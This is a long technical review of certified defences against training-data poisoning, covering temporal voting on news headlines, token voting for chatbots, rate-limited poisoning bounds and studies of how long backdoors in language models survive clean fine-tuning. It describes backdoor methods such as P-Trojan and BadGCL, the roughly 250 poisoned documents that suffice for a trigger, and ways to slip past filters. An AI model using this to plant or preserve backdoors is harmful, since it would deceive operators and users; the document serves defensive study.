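If only two sections get votes and the winner also wins ties, these certificates require the winner to have 12 votes from models the attacker can't reach. That means 12 of the oldest 16 models for an earliness of 8, and 12 of the oldest 13 for an earliness of 11. Each of those 13 models learned from a single month of headlines between one and two years older than the one it is classifying. Evidently many headlines contain clues to their section that hardly change in two years.

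Older data can hurt accuracy as well as help it. In Wang and Feizi's results, it hurt accuracy on World News and helped on Travel. This is probably because advice on cheap flights reads much the same in 2012 as in 2017, so old travel headlines are still useful examples, whereas world news changes with events. According to Misra, HuffPost also shifted towards world news between 2013 and 2017, so a model trained on an early month had fewer such headlines to learn from, and they covered different crises and leaders.

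Voting also treats honest change the same way as poison. Suppose the publisher opens a new section this month. None of the older models can vote for it, so if they all agree on some other section, the new one can't win until 12 or 13 monthly models have been trained on data that includes it, which takes about a year. This is the same 12-month ceiling, but here it works against the publisher. In practice the older models will often disagree, and the new section will then need fewer votes. The publisher could also use six models instead of 24, which would cut the delay to three or four months but also cap the certificates at three.

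### What the operator has to pay for and keep separate

Voting increases the computation needed for each prediction because every model has to run on every headline. With 24 separate neural networks, the publisher would do 24 times as much computation. In the benchmark the increase is tiny because RoBERTa processes each headline only once and all 24 linear classifiers use the same features. The smaller version of RoBERTa has over 100 million parameters. A linear classifier that uses its 768 features to sort headlines into 41 sections has about 31,500, so 24 of them have less than 1% as many parameters as RoBERTa.

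In their follow-up on the practical side of voting defences, Wang and Feizi also consider the accuracy that an operator loses by splitting a dataset among more models. Temporal aggregation avoids this loss because an extra model extends the vote one month further into the past. But with *n* = 1, each model still learns from only one month's headlines, an average of 66 per section. Raising *n* gives each model more data but lowers the duration ceiling by one month for every month added.

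The proof requires repeatable training, as it does for Deep Partition Aggregation, and some common practices would break it in less obvious ways. If operators started each training run from the previous model's parameters, as some at Google do, poison from March would affect every later model, and the certificate for a one-month attack would no longer hold. Removing duplicates can also let one month's data change another month's model. If an attacker posts a stock travel headline in March and an honest contributor posts the same one in April, an operator who deletes repeats will remove the honest copy from April's training data. Choosing training settings on a pool of headlines from all months also makes each model depend on other months' data.

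### A language model from the future

RoBERTa is the biggest link of this kind because all the models depend on its features. Poison in its training data could therefore affect all 24 votes at once. Wang and Feizi's proof assumes that RoBERTa is clean.

RoBERTa's training data came partly from places where outsiders can post. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) lists over 160 gigabytes of text from books, English Wikipedia, news articles, story-like web text, and web pages linked from Reddit. A page qualified for the Reddit portion if a post linking to it got at least three upvotes, which somebody with a few accounts could arrange. Carlini and colleagues' later work on Wikipedia snapshots and image datasets is a reason not to rely on the size of the training data for protection against poisoning.

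An attack on these sources has no earliness or duration in the benchmark, because RoBERTa's training data isn't part of the simulated calendar. A nine-month certificate therefore gives no protection against such an attack, however long it lasted.

The dates also cause a problem for the accuracy figures. The news portion of RoBERTa's training data contains 63 million English-language articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019, and *RoBERTa base model*, the model's download page on Hugging Face, gives the same dates. The crawl therefore covers the last 16 of the benchmark's 35 test months and continues for 14 months after them. This means the simulated publisher of February 2015 is using a language model that didn't exist until 2019 and was trained on reports of events that happened years after February 2015.

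This probably makes the accuracy figures somewhat too high for both the baseline and the vote. RoBERTa learned from unlabelled text, so it didn't train directly on HuffPost's choice of sections. But it may already have useful features for a politician's name before that name appears in the simulated training data, which would hide some of the distribution shift the benchmark is meant to include.

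A tester could fix the date mismatch by using a language model whose training data ends before February 2015. The models that Li and colleagues updated on monthly web crawls are the right general kind, since each has a known end date. The language model's training data could still contain poison from before that date, so the tester would have to state separately the assumption that this earlier data is clean. The tester could also drop the language model and classify headlines by counting the words in them. Accuracy would probably fall, but all the training data would then follow the same timeline. Training a separate RoBERTa for each of the 24 models would also solve the problem in principle, but Hugging Face reports that training one took 1,024 graphics processors.

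### Can models vote on text?

A headline classifier gives one answer, but a chatbot's reply may contain hundreds of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. The obvious way to extend voting to chatbots is to have the models vote on every token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) works out what such a vote can guarantee. Its method divides the training data without regard to dates and assumes a limit on the number of changed examples, but models trained on monthly data would face the same difficulties.

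Each token depends on the tokens before it, so a certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. It is useless if the attacker can change the third. Ghitu and Wicker therefore give a stretch of text the weakest certificate among its tokens.

On this basis, the guarantees cover only the first few words of a reply. In one experiment, Ghitu and Wicker divided human judgements about chatbot replies into 20 groups and trained a model on each, repeating this for three language models. On average, a plain majority vote guaranteed about the first six tokens of a reply against one changed training example, and half a token or less against nine.

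A run-off did better, with about eight tokens against one change and about one token against nine. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The models vote once to find the top two answers and again to choose between them, so a model whose first choice was eliminated can still affect the result. On image datasets this raised certified accuracy by up to 3 or 4 percentage points over a plain vote. It might also suit monthly models, whose votes may split among more answers as the news changes, but the operator would need a new proof covering both rounds.

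The guarantees are so short partly because any change of wording, even a harmless one, counts as a failure. Ghitu and Wicker call this kind of guarantee stability. They propose a weaker one, validity, which rules out only particular harmful text, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia.

Suppose ten models vote on the next word of some cleaning advice, with five votes for "water", four for "soap" and one for "ammonia". An attacker who controls one model can make "soap" win, but needs three to make "ammonia" win, taking two votes from "water" and one from "soap" so that "ammonia" has four votes and the others have three each. With the same 20 groups of data, validity guarantees held for 20 to 25 tokens against one changed example, and for eight or nine tokens against nine changed examples. The drawback is that somebody has to specify the harmful text in advance.

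Voting worked best on the task most like sorting headlines. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models, each on 100 examples, to choose which software tool an AI agent should call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to change the vote's result. That is about 0.5% of the data, the maximum possible for a vote with 100 examples per model.

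Response time rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 when one graphics processor ran all 500 models in turn. Enough processors in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Retraining only the last three layers of each model made the vote about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163 changes. All 500 models also start from the same pretrained language model, so the guarantee depends on that model being clean, as Wang and Feizi's does on RoBERTa.

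The vote may stop attacks much larger than its certificates cover. Ghitu and Wicker ran an existing attack that altered 10% of the human judgements to make the model mention a chosen subject, such as Tesla or Starbucks, in its replies. In every case they tried, the attack succeeded less often against the 20-model vote than against a single model. In the case where it worked best against a single model, the vote cut its success rate from 49% to 6%. An attack designed around the vote might do better.

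Voting by month could keep outdated answers in use, a problem that Ghitu and Wicker's random-looking groups don't have. A few weeks after a country changes its prime minister, only one or two of 24 monthly models would have learned the new name, and the vote could keep giving the old one for about a year. Operators retrain chatbots partly to keep such answers current. Monthly voting looks more useful for decisions that go out of date slowly, such as whether to refuse a dangerous request.

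## 2025: guarantees against attackers who watch each update

Wang and Feizi's certificates assume that an attack began recently or did not last long. An attacker who rates a chatbot's answers every day for years meets neither condition, and can also adjust later ratings after seeing how the model changes. Bose and colleagues presented a guarantee for this situation at the AISTATS conference in 2025. It assumes the attacker controls a limited share of the data but sets no limit on how long the attack lasts.

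### An attacker who chooses after every update

In this setting, the model learns from one example at a time. Each example comes from the attacker with a fixed probability *ε*, such as 2%, and otherwise from an honest source. The attacker sees all the past data and every version of the model before choosing an example. Few real attackers could see that much, but a proof that holds against this attacker also holds against weaker ones.

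The attacker's examples must stay within an allowed region, for instance within a certain distance of the average of the honest data. This constraint represents whatever filtering or rescaling the operator applies to new data.

Bose and colleagues treat the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of choices with partly random results. It has four parts:

- The state is the model's current parameters.
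- The action is the example that the attacker would plant next.
- The next state is the updated model. With probability *ε* it has learned from the attacker's example, and otherwise from a random honest one.
- The reward is the attacker's gain at that step, such as the model's error.

The attacker wants the highest average reward over an unlimited number of steps. The best strategy in this kind of problem depends only on the current state, so an attacker who knows the current model gains nothing from also knowing the model's history.

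### One calculation that covers every strategy

Nobody can test every strategy, so Bose and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program, which maximises one weighted sum subject to constraints on others. The unknowns are how often the model is in each state and what the attacker does there. The constraint is that, in the long run, the model enters each state as often as it leaves it. The parameters can take infinitely many values, so the program is infinitely large and a computer can't solve it directly.

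But every linear program has a partner, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual gives an upper limit on the original. Here a dual solution is a function *λ* that gives each possible model a number, roughly the future damage already stored in it. For a model *θ* and a planted example, calculate

(reward at *θ*) + (expected *λ* after the next update) − (*λ* at *θ*).

If this is never more than *c*, for any model and any allowed example, then no attacker's long-run average reward can exceed *c*. This is because, when the expression is summed over many steps, the *λ* after one update cancels the *λ* before the next, so only the first and last values of *λ* remain. If those stay bounded, they make almost no difference to the average over a long period.

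Any choice of *λ* gives a valid limit, but a poor choice gives one too high to be useful. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for *λ* because a computer can search through them efficiently.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator estimates the average of a stream of numbers whose true mean is 0. After each new number *z*, the estimate *θ* becomes

0.99*θ* + 0.01*z*.

The learning rate is 0.01. The attacker supplies 2% of the numbers, none of which can be above 10, and wants the estimate to be as high as possible. Let the reward be the estimate itself, and let *λ* = 100*θ*.

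Honest numbers average 0, so if the attacker's number is *z*, the next number is 0.02*z* on average. The expected *λ* after the update is therefore 100 × (0.99*θ* + 0.01 × 0.02*z*), or 99*θ* + 0.02*z*. The whole expression comes to

*θ* + (99*θ* + 0.02*z*) − 100*θ* = 0.02*z*.

The estimate has cancelled out, and 0.02*z* is at most 0.2, so no strategy can raise the long-run average above 0.2. An attacker who plants 10 every time reaches exactly 0.2.

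If the estimate starts at 0, its expected value after *t* steps of this attack is 0.2 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ). It gets halfway to 0.2 after about 69 steps and 90% of the way after about 230. With a learning rate of 0.001, getting halfway takes about 693 steps but the final bias is the same, so a short test would make the slower learner look much safer than it is.

A real operator doesn't know the true mean, so a filter would probably reject numbers too far from the current estimate. As the attacker raises the estimate, the filter accepts higher numbers. The limit becomes 10 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.204, using the formula Kloft and Laskov derived for their anomaly detector in 2010. The difference is tiny at 2% poison, but at 50% the limit would be 10 instead of 5.

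Watching the model doesn't help this attacker, because 10 is always the best number to plant. Watching can help when the target is a classifier. The classifier that Bose and colleagues studied learns only from examples it gets wrong or gets right by a narrow margin, so an attacker who can't see the current model may plant examples that no longer change it.

### Noise, images and ratings

In their first experiment, Bose and colleagues estimated averages of 20 numbers at once. The defence added random noise to every update. They tuned the noise on 10 randomly generated distributions and tested it on 50. *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, a summary from ServiceNow, where one of the researchers worked, reports a significant improvement over no defence.

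This result is puzzling. The noise averages zero, so in the worked example an attacker who always plants 10 would still cause a bias of 0.2, and the noise would add its own error. The same reasoning applies to 20 numbers, so the noise can't reduce the damage from the best possible attacker. It may have misled the attacker in the simulation, who chose each example in response to the current estimate.

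The classification experiments are more informative. They used pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (photos), with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned. The defence was to choose the learning rate and regularisation carefully. Regularisation keeps pulling the parameters towards zero. An operator has to choose both settings before seeing the data, so the researchers chose them on related tasks, using digit pairs such as 4 and 9 to choose settings for a classifier that had to tell 1s from 7s.

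For each choice of settings, they calculated a certificate and then tried three attacks. One flipped an example's label. The other two built an example to increase the model's error, one in a single large step and the other in several small ones.

The certificate is an upper limit on the damage the best attacker can do, and the most damaging attack tried gives a lower limit. In the experiments, every attack did less damage than the certified limit. When the gap between the two limits is wide, the tester can't tell whether the attacks were weak or the proof was loose.

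Both limits apply to hinge loss, which is 0 for an answer that is right by a comfortable margin and at least 1 for a wrong answer. The share of wrong answers therefore can't exceed the average hinge loss. A certificate of 0.3 guarantees that at most 30% of answers are wrong on average over time, but with a certificate of 1 or more, the classifier could still be wrong every time.

The last experiment used HelpSteer, a dataset of chatbot replies rated for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. Developers use such ratings to train a reward model, which then scores a chatbot's replies while the chatbot is being trained. Bose and colleagues found that poor settings left their reward model open to attack, while better settings gave lower certificates.

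The classifiers and reward models in these experiments were all linear. A pretrained network turned each image or piece of text into features, which the researchers reduced to 30 numbers, and only the linear model learned from the stream. Like Wang and Feizi's, the guarantee therefore assumes that the pretrained network is clean. The general theorem applies to any update rule, but calculating a useful limit for a deep network is much harder, and Bose and colleagues leave that to future work.

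### Does a time limit cover an attacker who adapts?

Bose and colleagues object that Wang and Feizi's attacker never reacts to the model. The certificates still cover an attacker who does react, because they hold for any headlines posted within the time limit, however the attacker chose them.

The same argument applies to certificates that limit the number of changed examples, provided the operator trains from a clean starting point each time.

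The guarantee can fail when a poisoned release changes what honest people contribute. Wang and Feizi define the clean data as what the operator would have collected without an attacker. Suppose a poisoned classifier keeps putting travel stories in the Wellness section, and honest contributors start labelling their own travel stories the same way. Their mislabelled headlines differ from the clean data, so they count as part of the attack, and each is dated when its contributor posted it.

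Suppose the attacker posts in months 33 to 35 and the effect on contributors lasts until collection ends in month 40. The effect raises the duration from three months to eight, but the earliness is eight months either way because it is counted from the attacker's first post to the end of collection. A publisher who banned the attacker after three months and relied on a three-month duration certificate would no longer have a guarantee. An eight-month earliness certificate would still cover the release trained on data up to month 40.

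Bose and colleagues' guarantee has a similar gap because it assumes that honest examples come from the same source whatever the model does. Their framework could include feedback, because it treats the model as the state and the honest data could be made to depend on that state. The operator would then need to know how people respond to a damaged model, which is hard to find out in advance.

### Limiting the time or the rate

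The two guarantees suit different attackers.

| | Time limit (2023) | Rate limit (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| How long the attack can last | Up to the certified limit | Forever |
| Share of new data the attacker can supply | Any | *ε* on average |
| Content of the poisoned examples | Anything | Must stay in the allowed region |
| What the proof guarantees | A particular prediction stays the same | The long-run average loss stays below a limit |
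| Natural change in honest data | Allowed | Not allowed |

Only the time limit is useful when an attacker supplies 90% of a news site's headlines for two months, and only the rate limit is useful when the attacker supplies 1% for ten years.

The 1% limit applies at every step, so an attacker can't save up a year's worth of poisoned data and use it all at once. On a site that receives 2,700 headlines a month, 1% of a year's data is about 324 headlines. Posting them all in one week would make them about a third of that week's data, far above the rate the proof allows.

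Like the benchmark's robust fraction, the long-run average can also hide a few very bad releases.

### How often a poisoned model spoils later data

Feedback from a model's past outputs into its training data is well documented even without an attacker. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows that retraining on such data can make the model more useful while also amplifying its biases. The feedback is more stable when the model reproduces the proportions in its training data instead of always choosing the most likely answer.

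Poison doesn't automatically spread through model-generated text. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) reports that text generated by poisoned language models rarely contains the poison, even when the attacker controlled as much as 40% of the original training data. The attacker doesn't choose the questions used to generate the text, and few of them concern the poisoned subject.

An attacker who can influence which outputs go into later training data has a better chance of succeeding. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, found that one user's ratings of a model's answers could make the next version repeat false claims to all users. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied a longer loop in which users pick their favourite outputs and the next model trains on them. A rival company might attack this loop by paying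 people to pick bad outputs.

Suppose an image generator produces two styles, A and B. When both are equally common, honest users pick A three times as often as B, and malicious users do the opposite. Under Wei and Zhang's formula for users who choose from a very large number of images, A eventually makes up all of the output if fewer than 25% of users are malicious, but only 70% if 40% are. The retraining loop can therefore correct a small attack, but a larger one does lasting harm. Wei and Zhang also show that mixing in real data is not enough by itself to prevent this.

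A few guarantees allow for feedback, where a system's decisions change the data it later learns from. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that repeated retraining on partly corrupted data in this setting reaches an approximately stable policy, with an error that depends on the amount of corruption. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves a related result without an attacker. If part of what the model predicts doesn't depend on the model, such as an item's real quality, suitably regularised retraining converges towards that part. Neither result guarantees that the model will be accurate at every release.

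### Extensions in 2026

The closest work from 2026 addresses different parts of the problem. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates cover language models with one to four billion parameters, but only for a fixed dataset with a limited number of changes. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) studies a model that learns from successive batches of data while an attacker who knows the current model poisons some of them.

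Hu and Duan ask when the model's extra error is certain to shrink to zero as more batches arrive. They consider methods that adjust the existing model but penalise large changes to it.

| Batches poisoned | Strength of each attack | Consistent push in one direction | Does the error shrink to zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Limited | Yes | No general guarantee |
| A constant share | Unlimited | Yes or no | No general guarantee |
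| A fixed number | Unlimited | Yes or no | Yes, with their defence |
| A constant share | Limited | No | Yes |

The worked example shows that more data does not remove the bias in the first case. If 2% of the numbers are always 10, the bias stays at 0.2. Bose and colleagues can still give a guarantee in this case because they only try to keep the damage below a limit.

Hu and Duan's defence against a fixed number of poisoned batches compares the two latest updates. If they differ too much, it discards both and goes back to the model before them. In their proof, which covers linear regression with poisoned labels, the error from the attack is proportional to *K*²/*T*, where *K* is the number of poisoned batches and *T* is the total number of batches, so doubling *K* quadruples the error for the same *T*.

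They tested the defence on a linear layer on top of a pretrained image model, and on a small neural network trained from scratch. In each test they divided the data into 100 batches and poisoned 10 chosen at random. The defence detected every attack, although with the pretrained model the attack was not clearly visible from accuracy alone.

The practical version of the defence raises an alarm when the difference is well above the average for recent batches. An attacker who starts with a little poison and adds slightly more each time might raise that average too, as in the boiling frog attack on network monitors. Poisoning random batches doesn't test for this strategy.

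## 2025 and 2026: how long poisoning survives later training

An operator whose checks miss a poisoned batch may still hope that later clean data will repair the model. Few attack results show whether it will, because most testers measured success straight after training on the poison. For example, a backdoor that works on 95% of triggered headlines in a news classifier's March release might still work on 95% of them in June, after more training on clean data, or it might work on none.

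Persistence is one of six measures that Fendley and colleagues propose for describing poisoning attacks. They define it as how well the effect survives defences, a change of task, or further training on clean data. Further training matters most to an operator who keeps updating a model, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well poisoning survives it.

### How many documents a backdoor needs

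Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and dataset size. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and ran each setup three times.

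Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the finished model wrote normally until the trigger appeared and produced gibberish afterwards. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a success.

With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not work. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training text.

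If poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data, operators who retrain on all past data can't rely on the archive's growth to weaken old poison. An attacker who planted enough documents in one month wouldn't need to add more as the archive grows.

But these 72 models can't show whether a backdoor survives later training. The researchers scattered the poisoned documents at random throughout the training run. With 250 documents, an average of only about 0.4% of the training came after the last one.

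### What clean training removed

Souly and colleagues studied forgetting in Pythia, a family of open language models with published copies from many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its 143,000 training steps and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they continued training the model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

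The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison. They varied the share of poisoned examples in a batch and how often a poisoned batch appeared. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so a tester who stopped early would have ranked them in the wrong order.

Souly and colleagues had only three such comparisons, so they decline to say which way of mixing produces the longest-lasting backdoor. They also make no claim about whether backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. The clean phase lasted only 1,700 steps, about 1.2% of Pythia's full training run.

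Another test poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training and then ran the remaining 995 steps on clean text. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 steps to 200 lowered it about as much as going from 200 to 400. Immediately after the attack, the model sometimes also switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Clean training soon corrected most of these mistakes while the backdoor still worked, so an operator searching for odd behaviour would then have had fewer clues.

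Clean data weakened the attack much more in some of their fine-tuning experiments. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero.

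Twenty poisoned examples at the start left a backdoor that later clean examples did not fully remove, but twenty at the end failed to create one. With 100 or more, poisoning at the end worked very well if the learning rate stayed constant. It failed if the rate shrank towards zero, because the last examples then hardly changed the model. The best time to attack therefore depends on the learning rate, as in Wang and Chaudhuri's experiments on data streams.

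Fine-tuning on data that targeted the planted behaviour removed backdoors fastest. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training. About 100 examples cut the success rate of a backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and a larger set brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. These results probably overstate how well safety training works, because the researchers knew that the backdoor involved answering in German. An operator who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't choose examples so precisely.

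### A backdoor designed to last

Cui, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, tested backdoors over two rounds of clean fine-tuning. They planted each backdoor in a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The backdoor was meant to make the model refuse to answer when the trigger appeared.

The first round was a clean-up, in which the user fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. In the second, the user trained it to write code and solve maths problems, with some clean reviews mixed in so that it would not forget the original task. The user did not know about the backdoor, and the attacker had no influence on either round.

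The table shows attack success rates for two of the three models that Cui and colleagues tested. BadNet uses rare words as a trigger, BadNet-CE uses a trigger chosen to work well at the start, and BadEdit changes the model's parameters directly. P-Trojan is the attack they designed to survive fine-tuning.

| Model | Attack | At release | After clean-up | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet | 46% | 0% | 0% |
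| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | BadEdit | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadNet-CE | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | BadEdit | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| LLaMA3.2-1B | P-Trojan | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan also kept 99% of its effect in the third model. Cui and colleagues summarise the older attacks' losses as 50% to 70%, but their detailed results vary far more. BadNet lost all its effect in one model, while BadEdit lost almost none in either model shown. One backdoor recovered slightly, from 4% after the clean-up to 17% after the new tasks, so an operator who tested only after the clean-up might have thought it was gone.

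Mixing in old data also helped P-Trojan survive. Without the clean film reviews in the second round, its success rate in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to 67%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews also fell, from 88% to 81%. Freezing part of the model preserved both the backdoor and the accuracy on reviews, but the model then solved only 10% of the coding problems, compared with 46% otherwise. The replayed reviews contained no poison, so checking old data before reusing it would not have stopped it from helping the backdoor survive.

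Cui and colleagues assume an attacker who trains the model, plants the backdoor and then publishes the result for others to download. This is a serious risk for an operator who builds on a public model. But this attacker has much more control than someone who can only post headlines to a news site, so the 99% figure doesn't show that poison in a later data stream would last as long.

### When the poison arrives in one task of many

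Research on continual learning is closer to a stream of updates. In a typical experiment, a model learns one group of image categories, called a task, and then another, usually without access to the earlier images. This makes forgetting more likely than in the news publisher's case, where new Travel and Politics headlines arrive every month and reinforce what the model learned before.

Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, studied an attacker who can poison one task but cannot see the model or any other task. They divided CIFAR-10's ten categories into five tasks of two. In the third task, they applied a standard distortion, such as blur, to every image in one of the two categories and left the labels correct. The model could then tell the two categories apart by the distortion,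 so classifying the images correctly depended less on learning what the objects looked like.

The experiment compared a model that learned the tasks in order with one that trained on all the categories together. The sequential model used a common method that discourages changes to its earlier predictions. The table gives accuracy on clean test images at the end of training.

| Categories | Together, clean | Together, poisoned | In order, clean | In order, poisoned |
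|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two tasks | 93.4% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 43.8% |
| Poisoned third task | 93.6% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 41.9% |
| Last two tasks | 92.4% | 92.7% | 63.9% | 50.2% |

The damage stayed within the poisoned task when the model trained on all the tasks together, but when it learned them in order, the poison also hurt categories it had already learned and those it had yet to learn. A test straight after the third task would have missed the damage to the last two tasks, because the model had not started them.

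The same test would have exaggerated the lasting damage to the poisoned task. Accuracy on that task was 21 points below the clean model's right after the attack but only 8 points below by the end, partly because the clean model had also forgotten much of the task by then.

The attack had to distort nearly every image in the chosen categories, and it did much less harm to models that kept clean examples from earlier tasks. Pawlak and colleagues point out that this protection is partly artificial because their attacker poisons only one task, so the stored examples are certain to be clean.

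They also tested a defence that saves the model before each task, measures how much the task changes the model's internal responses, and restores the saved copy if the change is unusually large. When 8% of tasks were poisoned, it caught 80% of the attacks that distorted every category and 60% of those that distorted half the categories. Its overall accuracy was 92.3% in the first case and 86.2% in the second, while a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 92%. Each false alarm means discarding a clean update, and these figures imply about one false alarm for every attack caught in the first case and about two in the second.

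### Filtering every task before the model learns it

Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, assumed an attacker who poisons the data for every task. In their experiments, they poisoned 5% of the training images in each task, over sequences of 5, 10 or 20 tasks.

Their defence gives each task its own small classifier, called an expert, on top of a shared image model that stays fixed. Before training an expert, it divides the images in each category into two groups by similarity. Poisoned images often resemble one another because they share a trigger, so the defence treats the more tightly packed group as suspicious and trains the expert on the other. It then guesses new labels for the suspicious images and readmits those that would change the classifier in roughly the same way as a typical image with that label.

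After the last task, the attack success rate was between 0.07% and 1.20% across three datasets and three attacks, and accuracy on clean images was between 91% and 99%. In a separate test on the ten-task dataset, removing the filtering and relabelling raised the success rate from 0.08% to 27.5%. Readmitting images made no clear difference in that test, but it raised accuracy from 62% to 91% in a version that chose between experts differently.

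These results are strong, but most come from a single run, and Lin and colleagues measured success only at the end, averaged over all the tasks. In the 20-task sequence, an average of 1.2% could mean 1.2% on every task, or 24% on one task and zero on the rest. The averages also don't show whether a backdoor worked temporarily during the sequence.

Lin and colleagues recognise that freezing an expert preserves anything it has learned, including a backdoor. If the filter misses the poison in one task, later clean data won't remove it. None of the three attacks was designed to get around this filter, and an attacker might evade it by varying the poisoned images enough that they don't form a tight group.

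### Backdoors that lasted for 35 tasks

In *BadGCL*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that classify the linked items in a graph, such as research papers that cite one another. The models learn two new categories in each task. The attacker interferes only with the first of 20 to 35 tasks, but can change the training procedure as well as the data, so this too is model poisoning.

In the easier of two tests, the model is told which task an item belongs to and only has to choose between that task's two categories. In the harder test, it has to choose among all the categories it has learned so far.

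| Attack | Final success, choosing between two categories | Final success, choosing among all categories |
|---|---|---|
| Eight older graph backdoors | 46% to 69% | 3% to 7% |
| P-Trojan, adapted to graphs | 84% to 91% | 58% to 68% |
| BadGCL | 95% to 99.9% | 95% to 99.9% |

The ranges cover several datasets and types of model. P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its effect through Cui and colleagues' two rounds of fine-tuning, but did noticeably worse over 20 to 35 tasks. That could be because the sequence was longer or because an attack made for text doesn't transfer well to graphs.

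The older backdoors seem to survive fairly well in the easier version and almost disappear in the harder one. I suspect the easier version is misleading, because a model that ignored the trigger and guessed between two categories would give the attacker's answer half the time. A success rate of 50% is therefore weak evidence that any backdoor is left.

Li and colleagues also returned a model to the first task partway through a 20-task sequence. The backdoor became stronger each time, with no further action by the attacker. This matters for operators who replay old data or whose incoming data is seasonal, because a backdoor that has faded might return when similar data does.

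The most effective of the five defences tested reduced BadGCL's success rate from 99% to 92% in one of the easier tests, but it also lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points. The methods that preserve a model's old knowledge also preserved the backdoor, as happened in Cui and colleagues' experiments with replayed film reviews.

### Ratios, drops and what a clean model would do

These studies measure persistence differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Cui and colleagues divide the backdoor's success rate after later training by its rate at release. Li and colleagues report how far the rate fell, which they call backdoor forgetting. A backdoor that falls from 20% to 18% looks more persistent on both measures than one that falls from 100% to 50%, because it keeps 90% of its original rate rather than 50% and loses 2 points rather than 50. But the one that still works 50% of the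 time is far more dangerous. BadEdit, for example, had a reported persistence of 100% in the LLaMA model although it worked only about half the time.

A tester should therefore give the success rates themselves at release and after each update. It also helps to know how often a model trained without poison gives the attacker's answer when it sees the trigger. Call that rate *C*, the success rate at release *S*₀, and the success rate after *t* clean updates *S*ₜ. A ratio that counts only the effect of the poison is

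(*S*ₜ − *C*) / (*S*₀ − *C*).

If the model chooses between two categories and *C* is 50%, a fall in attack success from 100% to 60% leaves 10 of the original 50 points above *C*, or 20%, whereas the plain ratio would be 60%. Because *C* can change as the model learns, the tester should remeasure it at each update, using a clean model with the same training history. The ratio becomes unstable if *S*₀ is close to *C*, but then the attack barely worked initially.

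### How many releases an attack can reach

If an operator retrains from a clean starting point each time, planted examples can affect a release only if they are in its training data. The maximum number of releases an attack can reach then depends only on the dates.

Assume one release after each collection period, and an attack that runs from period *a* to period *b*. Its duration is *d* = *b* − *a* + 1. With a window of *w* periods, the release after period *t* trains on periods *t* − *w* + 1 to *t*. The poison can reach it if *t* is at least *a* and *t* − *w* + 1 is at most *b*. The first release affected is therefore the one after period *a*, and the last is the one after period *b* + *w* − 1. The total is

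(*b* + *w* − 1) − *a* + 1 = *d* + *w* − 1.

With a six-month window, a three-month attack from March to May can reach 3 + 6 − 1 = 8 releases, from March's to October's.

For temporal aggregation, in which the newest *k* models vote and each trains on *n* periods, the voters' training data together covers the latest *n* + *k* − 1 periods. Putting that in place of *w* gives

*d* + *n* + *k* − 2.

| Training data for each release | Releases a three-month attack can reach |
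|---|---|
| Latest month | 3 |
| Latest six months | 8 |
| Latest 24 months, one model | 26 |
| Latest 24 months, one model per month, with a vote (*n* = 1, *k* = 24) | 26 |
| All past data | All from the first poisoned month onwards |

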